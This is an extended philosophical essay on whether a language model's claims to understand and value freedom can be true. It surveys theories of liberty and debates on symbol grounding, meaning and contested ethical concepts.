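# Can an AI system that claims to understand freedom be said to have values?

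## What the question asks: freedom, concepts and values

Language models are neural networks that produce text, and companies offer them to the public as assistants that answer questions on almost any subject. When asked what freedom means, such an assistant will usually explain competently that being left alone differs from being in charge of one's own life, and that philosophers have defended both ideas, with an example of each. It may then add that it understands freedom and values it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what would make those two claims true, and about whether evidence for one supports the other. Their dispute draws on old arguments about how words get their meaning and whether a person can grasp a moral idea without caring about it, and on recent experiments that examine what models compute and how they behave.

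We can explain an AI system's claim to understand freedom by describing how developers build the system, without mentioning understanding or values. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers first give it an enormous body of text, split into words and parts of words, and have it predict each piece from those before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the parameters to make the pieces that actually followed slightly more probable. After enough training, the network can continue almost any passage, including an essay on liberty. The developers then turn the predictor into an assistant. They train it on sample conversations, have people (or other models working from written guidelines) compare its answers, and adjust it to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

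An assistant trained on human writing and raters' scores would probably praise freedom, because people have often praised it and raters have little reason to mark such praise down. Its claim to understand freedom is a self-report, a statement by a system about its own understanding, values or states, and the assistant could well make it whether or not it was true. The claim's origin in training does not make it false, since some children come to mean the praise of freedom they learned from parents and schools.

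### Meaning, understanding and valuing

A system that says "I understand freedom and I value it" makes two claims, and both presuppose that the word "freedom" in its output means freedom. Whether it does is a question of grounding, the connection between a symbol or an internal state and something other than further symbols. The problem of how symbols could acquire such a connection is called the symbol grounding problem. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, as the name "Oxford" is connected to a city. Freedom is harder to ground in this way than Oxford, because one can point at an open gate or a signed deed of release, but neither is freedom itself.

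Even if the word "freedom" means something when an AI system uses it, the system may lack the concept. A child can read aloud from a lease that the tenant shall have "quiet enjoyment" of the flat, a phrase with a settled legal meaning, and have no idea whether a landlord who lets himself in without notice has breached it. She lacks the concept, which is whatever lets a person or a system sort cases, draw inferences and use a word correctly. Someone who has the concept of freedom can tell a locked door from a door too heavy to move, and can work out that a pardon makes a prisoner freer while a comfortable mattress does not. Having a concept is a matter of degree, and a system might draw inferences well but handle unfamiliar cases badly.

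Understanding the concept of freedom does not seem to guarantee valuing it. A secret policeman may suppress free speech because he understands better than most citizens what it makes possible. Here, to hold a value is to be stably disposed to treat something as a reason in judgement, choice and response. A person who values freedom counts its loss against an otherwise attractive plan, gives up something to keep it, and reacts when somebody takes it away. They do so consistently over time and however a questioner words the choice. Rival accounts of valuing add further conditions, such as emotion or reflective endorsement, and some philosophers deny that the policeman fully understands freedom. Even so, his case is reason enough not to assume that someone who can define freedom well is committed to it.

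A person can also value freedom intensely without being able to define it well, as a prisoner who has never read political theory might. He needs some grasp of what he wants, but it may show mainly in whether he walks out when the gate is unlocked, and hardly at all in what he can explain. A language model, by contrast, can explain freedom fluently, but researchers have to run experiments to get a record of its choices.

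### Learning a concept "without human interpretation"

The claim that a model formed its concept of freedom without human interpretation may be about training or about content. As a claim about training, it means that nobody gave the network a list of situations labelled "free" and "unfree". As a claim about content, it means that what the internal state is about does not depend on how a human reads it. Tree rings, for example, track a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them, whereas a red line on a map stands for a road only because people read it that way. If some quantity inside a network rises whenever a text describes a captive, a researcher can name it the freedom signal, but the name does not settle whether the quantity is about freedom only because people interpret it that way.

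Each claim can hold without the other. If students label ten thousand short stories "free" or "unfree" and developers train a small network on those labels, the network might develop a state that tracks a real difference between the stories with no further help from a reader, even though human labels shaped it. A second network might learn from unlabeled text and contain a pattern that looks like freedom only because an investigator searched for one and chose the examples that displayed it.

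Training on text largely meets the condition that no human labelled the concept, but the text itself is full of human interpretation. Whoever wrote that a man "escaped", "absconded" or "regained his liberty" had already taken a view of the event. Court judgments, glossaries and encyclopedias state outright which situations count as free, so a large body of text contains something close to labels, though nobody prepared them for that purpose. Human judgement enters more directly when developers train the assistant, because a rater who prefers one answer about freedom to another is judging how the system uses the word. The absence of a labelled list is therefore weak evidence that a model arrived at the concept of freedom independently of human thought. Stronger evidence would have to concern the content of the model's internal state, or come from a system that learned without human writing.

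### Rival conceptions of freedom

A claim to understand or value freedom must also specify which kind of freedom it means. Isaiah Berlin observed in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) that almost every moralist has praised freedom, and that the word is open to almost any interpretation. He distinguished two senses. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by other people, and the wider the area, the freer the person. In Berlin's example, a man who cannot jump ten feet into the air has lost no liberty, because nobody is stopping him. Whether a man too poor to buy bread is unfree depends on whether other people's arrangements keep him poor, so applying even this simple conception can require a theory of how a society works.

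Positive liberty is being one's own master. Berlin tied it to the question "By whom am I ruled?", whereas negative liberty concerns how far others interfere. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a driver who is addicted to cigarettes. She keeps turning towards a tobacco shop, although this will make her miss an appointment she cares about. She has negative liberty because nobody blocks her way, but she lacks positive liberty because she does not govern herself. Berlin feared that the idea of positive liberty could be used to justify coercion. Once a theorist has divided the driver into a higher self that wants to keep the appointment and a lower self that wants the cigarette, a ruler can coerce her in the name of the higher self and call the result her freedom.

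The American philosopher Gerald MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, denied that negative and positive freedom are two concepts. In his analysis, every intelligible statement about an agent's freedom has the form "*x* is free from *y* to do or become *z*", where *x* is the agent, *y* is a constraint or barrier, and *z* is an action or a condition of character or circumstance. Speakers often leave out one of these and rely on the context to supply it. MacCallum reads "free beer", for example, as a statement about people, who are free from the usual requirement of payment to drink it. "The sky is free of clouds" falls outside the analysis because it has no agent. On this view, the two parties in the driver's case share one concept of freedom but disagree about *x* and *y*. One takes *x* to be the whole woman and *y* to be roadblocks, while the other takes *x* to be her rational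 self and counts a craving as *y*.

In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Quentin Skinner began from the widespread belief among theorists in one such overarching formula, and he attributed much of that belief to MacCallum's article. The formula fits the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which the disputants share, and conceptions, which are their rival accounts of what it consists in. It also offers a modest test of understanding. Someone who has the concept of freedom should be able to identify, in a given sentence, who is free, from what, and to do what.

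MacCallum also blamed the confusion on parties who opposed each other on many other issues and who each tried to claim the favourable attitudes attached to the word "freedom" for their own side. A listener therefore learns rather little from hearing a speaker praise freedom, whether the speaker is a senator or a language model.

The most direct rival to Berlin's negative liberty comes from the republican tradition, which traces itself to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026), its leading contemporary defender, defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that no other agent has the power to interfere in a person's choice at will, or more or less at will. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could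 fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. In his terms, she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks by permission.

Republicans traditionally called such power "arbitrary". Pettit insists that the word is descriptive here, meaning roughly "unchecked" and not implying that the power is unjust. If he is right, someone with no stake in the matter could apply his definition by finding out who can do what to whom. But some theorists discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if somebody is morally responsible for it. On their view, nobody could tell who is unfree without making moral judgements. How far a system can understand freedom without evaluating anything may therefore depend on the conception of freedom.

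### The slave with a kind master

These conceptions differ clearly in the case of a slave with a kind owner. The law allows the owner to command, beat and sell him, but the owner does none of this. The slave gets up when he pleases, works at what he pleases and says what he thinks. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit describes the Roman version, in which the master is also so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him.

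Under the plain form of non-interference, the slave is free over this range of choices because his master has not removed, penalised or lied about any of the options. Berlin accepted the parallel result for states when he wrote that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* draws out two consequences that many readers find harder to accept. This slave is freer than the slaves of a brutal owner, and a slave who stays out of trouble by learning to read his master's moods becomes freer as his insight improves.

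Freedom as non-domination depends on what the master could do if he chose to, and whether anything would stop him. He could do nearly anything unchecked, so the slave is unfree even on days when the master leaves him alone. The slave's skill at managing his owner may improve his life, but only a change in the laws and customs that give the owner his power would make the slave freer. The same encyclopedia entry quotes Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

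In MacCallum's formula, the two sides agree about *x*, the slave, and *z*, the things he might do, but differ over *y*, the constraint. One side holds that a constraint must be an act of interference, and the other that an unchecked power to interfere is enough.

Whether the slave has positive liberty depends on what self-mastery means. If it means that nobody else has the final say over him, he lacks it, because his owner rules him. If it means acting on the desires that he wants, on reflection, to have, he may have it. The philosopher John Christman focuses instead on how a person came by his desires. On that account, the slave may lack positive liberty if he has been manipulated through years of dependence into wanting only what his master would like him to want.

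Some defenders of negative liberty reject the verdict that a slave is free if his master leaves him alone. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to a person and on how probable it is that someone will obstruct them. A slave who can go to market only if he flatters his owner lacks the option of going without flattering him, so he is already less free in the negative sense. This reply works for most real slaves, but less well as the master grows kinder. If the master demands no flattery and the chance that he will ever interfere approaches zero, the slave approaches full freedom on this measure, even though the master still owns him. Republicans think this is the wrong answer and hold that interference must be impossible, not just improbable. Critics reply that a stranger could always stab a passer-by, so if the mere possibility of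 interference removed freedom, nobody would be free to walk down a street. Republicans then say that interference *with impunity* must be impossible, and critics ask how often interference must be prosecuted to meet that standard.

Jonah Goldwater, in *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020), thinks both sides are wrong to concede that anyone could own a slave without interfering with him. A prison cell interferes even with a prisoner who sits still, since otherwise he could free himself by not moving. Goldwater argues that laws work like the cell's walls, so the slave's legal condition restricts what he can do at every moment, whatever the owner's temper. This lets defenders of negative liberty keep the intuition that the slave is unfree, and it is persuasive about options that the law itself closes, such as leaving for good. It seems weaker for things the master gladly allows. The master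 does not block these, though he could whenever he chose, and counting that power as interference comes close to Pettit's position under another name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as unresolved whether republicans have found a distinct concept of freedom.

Competent philosophers disagree about whether the slave is unfree, so "the slave is unfree" cannot serve as the correct answer in a test of understanding. The case is also a poor test of a language model because books, lectures and encyclopedias have retold it many times, and a model may reproduce the familiar verdict along with the story. Varying the case makes it more informative. If the master turns cruel while the law stays the same, a judge who thinks of freedom as simple non-interference should report a loss of freedom, while one who thinks of it as non-domination should report none. If a new statute strips the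 master of his powers while his conduct stays the same, the second judge should report a gain in freedom and the first should report no change.

Defenders of republicanism also use a reverse case from Pettit. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and is accountable to her.

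A system that firmly grasps either conception of freedom should judge each version of the case by the feature that matters under that conception, including versions set in an office or a marriage that never mention slavery. It could do this perfectly and still give the slave's condition no weight when making a decision that affects him.

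## Arguments about whether a machine's words can have meaning

A system might judge every version of the slave's case correctly, but its judgments would be about slavery only if its words meant something. The best-known argument that a computer's words mean nothing to it predates today's assistants by about forty years.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a set of detailed rule-books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, a language he does not know. He looks up the shapes in the rule-books and passes back the shapes they prescribe, which the people outside take for sensible answers. Gubelmann (2024) notes in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that Searle's target was the computational theory of mind, which holds that the mind is a computing system.

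Searle's argument starts from the premise that a computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape. He imagines following such rules well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker while understanding no Chinese. Because he is running the program, he should gain whatever a computer gains by running it. He concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Critics have mostly attacked the inference from Searle's not understanding Chinese to the computer's not understanding it. In the room he does the work of a processor, which is one part of a machine, but the claim he was disputing was that the whole system of man, rule-books and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered this "systems reply" by supposing that he memorises the rule-books and works outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, he argued, and still understand no Chinese. His critics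 respond that the man would now have a second set of abilities that he cannot report on, so his sincere "I don't understand Chinese" is weak evidence about the system. The systems reply blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands anything.

Other critics proposed putting the room inside the head of a robot with sensors and limbs. Gubelmann reports general agreement that this does not solve the problem. Searle would receive signals from a camera as well as sheets of Chinese, and he could not read the signals either.

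### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used Searle's thought experiment, which is mainly about understanding, to ask how symbols get their meaning. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads only to other strings. With an English dictionary, such a learner might go from "freedom" to "liberty", then to "restraint", and a few steps later back to "freedom", without ever encountering an actual prisoner or gate.

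Harnad's reasoning applies to any system that handles symbols purely by shape. A symbol's shape does not determine what it refers to, and its relations to other symbols do not help, since their shapes do not determine what they refer to either. Any meaning must therefore come from the people who read the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this extrinsic meaning in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). It is the kind of meaning a red line has when it stands for a road on a map.

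Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses through two kinds of representation. One kind copies the pattern an object makes on the sense organs, and the other keeps only the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. A learner who has grounded enough words in this way can learn the rest from definitions. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad adds that the words in a definition must already be grounded for the learner, but need not be grounded for the source. Someone who knows what masters and servants are could therefore learn what "non-domination" means from a chatbot, but this would not be evidence that the chatbot's own words are grounded.

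The dictionary comparison may understate how much information the relations among words can carry. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. These patterns of use reflect the structure of some parts of the world. Red is closer to orange than to green, for example, and the way people use the three words may reflect this. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a model trained on text, a few colour words with their numerical computer codes, then asked it for the codes of other colour words. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its internal arrangement of colour words roughly matches the arrangement of the colours.

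This is good evidence that text carries information about the world, but it is a weaker reply to Harnad, because many different things can share one structure. A railway map with the names removed might fit two cities equally well, and a reader couldn't tell from the map alone which one it showed. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what could pick out the network of representations that belongs to our world from indefinitely many coherent ones. In the colour experiment, the examples that Patel and Pavlick supplied helped to pick out the right network.

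### Form without meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a version of Harnad's problem to language models. They define form as "any observable realization of language", such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a model trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, because it sees only one side of that relation.

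Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers the islanders itself. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will give itself away when a bear attacks one islander and she begs for advice on defending herself with some sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with a stick, so it cannot advise her.

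That prediction now looks wrong. Gubelmann adds to the story two more islanders who are experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give excellent advice without ever having encountered a stick. He also cites Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), who pointed out that most people would be no help against a bear either, and nobody doubts for that reason that they understand English.

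Good advice about bears shows only that a lack of meaning, if there is one, need not show up in performance, so it does not refute the argument about meaning. Two other replies challenge the argument's premises. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that models receive more than bare form, because the words in a text come with a history of meaningful use. In an example based on theirs, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so what she says is false, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though she has no other beliefs about him. She refers to him because she picked up his name from a community that uses it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model could do the same.

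Piantadosi and Hill (2022) instead reject the definition of meaning. They argue that a word can have meaning without reference, through its conceptual role, which is the part it plays in reasoning alongside other concepts. Text contains much evidence about conceptual roles. For example, "freedom" often appears in arguments about prisons, censorship and consent, and a model might learn from these arguments which conclusions people draw from which premises.

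### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept Harnad's view that meaning requires a connection to the world, and they argue that some language models have one. Their "vector grounding problem" restates Harnad's problem for systems that calculate with vectors. They ask how a vector could be about anything in the world, independently of how a human reader interprets it.

They first distinguish five relations that researchers have called grounding, which the word "prison" can illustrate. Referential grounding connects the word to actual prisons. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the clang of a cell door. Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "guard" and "sentence". Two speakers achieve communicative grounding when they make sure both are using "prison" to include, say, police cells. Epistemic grounding connects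 the word to a store of information, as when a program looks up a prison's address in a database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations to further representations. A memory of a clang can help make a word about doors only if the memory is already about a door. Two speakers can agree on a usage only if their thoughts already have content, and a database entry is more text. Logical words such as "and" are a partial exception, because their meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, Harnad's appeal to the senses does not solve the grounding problem he posed, and a model's lack of eyes and hands does not show that its words are meaningless. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant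 but thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière explain what makes a state refer to something by drawing on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which the content of an inner state depends on its function. They require that the state carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and that the system use the state because of that information. A representation, unlike smoke, can also be mistaken, so the state must have a history of selection or learning that gave it the *function* of carrying the information. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured them for responding to edges. When an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that is not there, they misrepresent the scene.

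Suppose a pattern in a model's vectors becomes stronger whenever the model processes text about prisons. Such text exists largely because prisons do, so the pattern carries information about prisons, though only through a long chain of human writers. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't object to this indirectness, because most people can refer to enriched uranium only through a similar chain. The model must also use the information, which it would not be doing if altering the pattern made no difference to what it wrote about prisons.

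The clearest source of the required history is the later training on feedback. Suppose someone asks whether Alcatraz still holds prisoners. One answer is that it does, and another is that it closed in 1963 and is now a tourist attraction. Raters instructed to favor factual accuracy prefer the second. Over many such comparisons, training strengthens internal states that carry information about which buildings are working prisons, because that information makes the answers more accurate. On the teleosemantic account, tracking prisons is now the function of those states. If the model later describes a museum as a working prison, it has made a mistake about the world as well as produced an unlikely continuation of a text. Frequent mistakes would not remove the content, just as a deer that bolts at every rustle still represents predators.

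It is less clear what this training selects for. Raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so if most of them thought Alcatraz was still open, training would strengthen states that matched their mistake. One could then say that the function of these states is to track what raters will accept. Teleosemantics has long faced a version of this problem. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, and its evolutionary history fits about equally well whether we say its visual state represents flies or small dark things. The problem seems manageable for prisons, because raters can look up the facts and their opinions will mostly follow them. It is more serious for words, including many ethical terms, that raters disagree about and have no way to look up.

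Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case for training on text alone. Although this training only rewards predicting the next piece of text, a network with limited capacity can often predict better by representing the situation described than by memorising descriptions, because there are far more possible descriptions than situations. If a man in a story has been locked in a cell, a model that represents this can predict that he will wait for the guard rather than go to the shops, however the author worded the arrest.

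Their main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet they found that its internal states encoded the position of the pieces. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then edited the internal state so that it marked an opponent's piece as the player's own, and the network predicted moves that fitted the altered board. The network was therefore using the encoded position, and on this account training had given those states the function of tracking the board.

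Unlike ordinary writing, Othello has strict rules and a small, fixed set of pieces. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore claim only that text prediction can ground words in limited domains. Fiction also complicates the argument, because a state that helps a model follow a novel set in an invented prison need not track any real prison.

Their account also implies that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. The success or failure of the robot's movements never changes the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. In a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they point to newer robot systems that are trained on images, language and action together, and in which success in the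 world does shape some internal states.

The same post raises the possibility that models' internal states represent features of the world that match no human concept, because models learn under pressures very unlike those that shaped human thought. This matters for any claim that a model has the concept of freedom. A state that researchers associate with "prison" might represent prisons together with boarding schools and hospitals, or something for which people have no word.

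One reader of the post objected that meaning is not a matter of causal connection. A thermometer's reading correlates with temperature, the reader wrote, but the thermometer does not understand temperature, and a more complicated causal chain would not change that in principle. Coelho Mollo and Millière need not disagree about understanding, since they claim only that a model's internal states and outputs can be about things. But their case relies heavily on teleosemantics, so someone who thinks that no causal history could make one thing be about another will reject it. That person will then need some other account of how brain states come to be about anything.

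### The argument from communicative intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and her listeners naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though a more charitable reading was available. The word "free" is also ambiguous. "He is free on Tuesday" may mean that a prison is releasing him or that he has no appointments, and the speaker's intention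 seems to decide which.

They then extend the point to every word. Sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and people could have adopted any of infinitely many conventions for using them. In Britain "boot" can mean part of a car, while in Canada it means footwear. To use the word with one of these meanings, a speaker has to follow one set of conventions, which requires beliefs about what the word means and an intention to convey something with it. These attitudes can be implicit. A child who has never heard of conventions has the right kind of intention if she says there is something in the boot because she thinks there is.

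Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to deny that models have even implicit intentions of this kind. Before a model processes a text, software splits it into pieces chosen for efficiency, and the pieces often don't match units of meaning. The sequence "bat" receives the same vector whether it refers to an animal or a piece of equipment. The same type of network can also process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its calculations marks the data as language. Finally, training teaches the network to predict pieces of text, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which pieces tend to follow which.

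The claim about "bat" holds only for the start of the process. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that training produces vectors that are sensitive to context, so "bat" gets a different vector in a passage about caves than in a report of a cricket match. A model can therefore separate the two uses in most real conversations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that separating two uses of a word is not the same as referring to an animal with one of them, and that a set of vectors remains open to countless interpretations. Their argument would then depend on whether anything connects the vectors to the world, and no longer on ambiguity. Teleosemantics offers a theory of that connection.

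Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the appeal to deference in the example of Lucy and Peano. Saul Kripke, who inspired much of the view that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same bearer as the people she heard it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, the name no longer refers to the emperor when she uses it for her pet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a new user inherits a word's meaning from its past use only by intending to continue that use. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only an intention to take part in a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models have this intention, but they see none that models lack it.

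Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) drop the requirement of intention. On their view, a name used by a system refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model holds information about people rather than about strings of text. They add that millions of men are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali happened to be the dominant source, a bank's chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a serious problem for a theory that permanently assigns each name a single source. A theory that let the conversation help determine the referent would handle such cases better, but its defenders would have to explain how the model's use of context differs from an intention to talk about the customer.

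Hattiangadi and Schoubye test the appeal to conceptual role on "and", the word most favourable to their opponents. Its rules are simple: from *A* and *B* one may infer "*A* and *B*", and from "*A* and *B*" one may infer either part. A model might follow these rules perfectly. But an electronic AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, and it may only be controlling a light. The rules describe the meaning of "and" only if *A* and *B* already stand for things that can be true or false, so the role cannot supply meaning to a system that has none. "Freedom" has a far richer role, which another system is less likely to share by accident, but this does not explain why the role concerns freedom.

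If a model's outputs mean nothing, something else must explain why they are useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell an English sentence. A passer-by reads the sentence as if an English speaker had written it, though she knows nobody did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can gain real knowledge by treating a model's output this way. The comparison does not explain why a model's output is so often worth reading. An ant's trail spells a true sentence only by luck, whereas a model's accuracy depends on training that drew on true sentences and rewarded accurate ones.

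Much of the dispute depends on what an implicit intention requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker implicitly intends to assert something when her thought of it explains her words. If training has given some of a model's states content, and those states cause its outputs, the model comes close to meeting that description. To deny that the model has such intentions, they would have to show that its states lack content or that an intention requires something more, such as a desire to be understood. Their argument therefore depends more on the vector grounding problem than it first appears.

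### Gubelmann's case that the problem does not arise

Gubelmann thinks both sides are trying to solve a problem that language models do not have. He separates an engineering problem from a philosophical one. If a system cannot fetch a cup because it cannot match the word "cup" to anything its camera picks up, it has an engineering problem, whatever anyone thinks about meaning. The philosophical problem is supposed to remain even when the system works perfectly, and Gubelmann argues that it would disappear if theorists gave up certain assumptions.

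Gubelmann traces those assumptions to Jerry Fodor's version of the computational theory of mind. Fodor held that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, whose symbols the brain manipulates. Given that theory, Harnad could reasonably ask how the symbols get their meaning, since nobody is aware of them or decides what they stand for. Gubelmann sees no good reason to think that a neural network contains such a language, so he holds that Harnad's question does not apply to one.

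The grounding problem could still arise for the English words in a model's output, but only if words have meaning because they map on to things, a view Gubelmann calls a correspondence theory. He prefers a pragmatic theory, in which language is a social practice and an expression's meaning consists in the norms for using it correctly. Someone who calls a prisoner "free" while locking him in a cell has broken those norms, and other speakers can correct the mistake. Gubelmann argues that once the norms are in place, there is no further gap between words and the world for grounding to close.

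This removes Harnad's problem for anyone who accepts the pragmatic theory, and it explains why the octopus could do so well. It is less effective against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who can ask whether a pattern of activity represents prisons without assuming that the pattern is a word in an inner language, just as neuroscientists ask whether a neuron represents edges.

The pragmatic theory also sets a demanding standard. In slides for a workshop talk, Gubelmann (2024) says that models can pick up the regularities that arise because people follow the norms of language. He sees no limit in principle to how well models could perform on linguistic tasks, but adds that they do not understand meaning on the philosopher Robert Brandom's pragmatist view. A model may conform to a norm without following it, much as a river keeps to the border between two countries without respecting it. Gubelmann's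 argument leaves open whether training on corrections could turn conforming into following.

### How far the arguments reach

None of these arguments shows that training on text makes meaning impossible. Those that come closest depend on a contested premise, either that text is bare form or that only a speaker's intentions can give words their meaning. The case for meaning is also conditional, since it relies on teleosemantics. It is fairly strong for "prison" if the model's training rewarded accurate answers about prisons, but weaker for a word that training never checked against any fact. So even if some of a model's words can have meaning, "freedom" may not be one of them.

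These views differ on whether a model's claim to value freedom can mean anything. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that prints "I value freedom" has said nothing, true or false, and readers who take the sentence as a confession or a lie have supplied the meaning themselves. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the sentence may be about something, and so may be true or false, but they do not claim that the model would understand it. They suggest that the internal states of language models are similar to neurons in the visual cortex, which represent edges without knowing what an edge is.

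## Arguments about what gives ethical terms their meaning

A child can learn the word "dog" from someone who points at dogs, but nobody can point at freedom in the same way. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), the philosopher Ian Carter recalls visiting the border between East and West Germany when he was ten. He and his father stood in front of a wide strip of grass, with a fence and watchtowers beyond it. His father told him that if he walked onto the grass, the soldier in the tower would shout "Halt!", and that if he kept walking, the soldier would shoot. The boy could see the grass, the fence and the soldier, but his lack of freedom to cross lay in what the soldier would do if he tried, which he learned from his father's words.

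This does not necessarily prevent a system trained on text from understanding freedom, since people often write about what would happen if someone did something. The word "freedom" causes more trouble because it usually expresses approval of whatever it describes, and because competent speakers disagree about where it applies. Walking closer can settle whether a shape in the fog is a dog, but people who disagree about whether a kind master's slave is free may already know all the same facts about him.

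### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes of this kind are both endless and reasonable. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores or judges, in which "the champions" are the team that plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Play never stops, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to convert everyone else. They are all arguing about who plays the same game best, but no general principle could settle it.

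Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can lay down in advance.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, and maintains its own use against theirs.
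6. All parties trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an admired team of the past.
7. Competition between them plausibly helps to develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie added the last two conditions to separate a contested concept from a muddle in which people use one word for two unrelated things.

Gallie's own examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, and he mentioned liberty only in passing. Freedom fits most of his conditions for an essentially contested concept fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes negative and positive liberty as rival interpretations of a single political ideal, and Gallie's disputants are related in the same way. An exemplar is harder to name, but the freeing of slaves is a plausible candidate, because nearly every theorist agrees that an ordinary slave is unfree and that emancipation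 makes him freer. This would also explain why people disagree about the kind master's slave. Emancipation normally ends both ill-treatment and the master's legal power, but this slave is subject only to the legal power.

Gallie concluded in a footnote that one person's proper use of a contested concept gives others "no sure guide" to that person's next use of it, which may be equally proper. This matters for a language model, which learns from past uses of words in text. Past uses are an excellent guide to applying the word "dog", but they may not settle whether a delivery driver is unfree because a computer program allocates his shifts and can drop him without explanation. Someone has to decide which parts of freedom matter most in his case, and other competent speakers may decide differently.

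### Thick terms

Gallie's first condition requires a contested concept to be evaluative. Philosophers call a term thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "rude" do, and thin if it does little besides evaluate, as "wrong" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* surveys a long dispute about whether a thick term's description can be separated from its evaluation. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, so that an evaluation follows from a plain description. Her critics offer "lewd" as a counterexample, because someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it. Simon Blackburn and others conclude that such words are merely "loaded", meaning that they are descriptive and the evaluation comes from how people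 commonly use them.

John McDowell argued that the descriptive and evaluative sides of a word like "lewd" cannot be separated. Suppose an outsider cannot even imagine sharing the sexual morality behind the word. McDowell thought she could never learn to apply it to all the new cases that insiders would, because she could not see what those cases have in common without understanding why insiders object to them. If he is right, no purely descriptive definition would match how insiders use the word.

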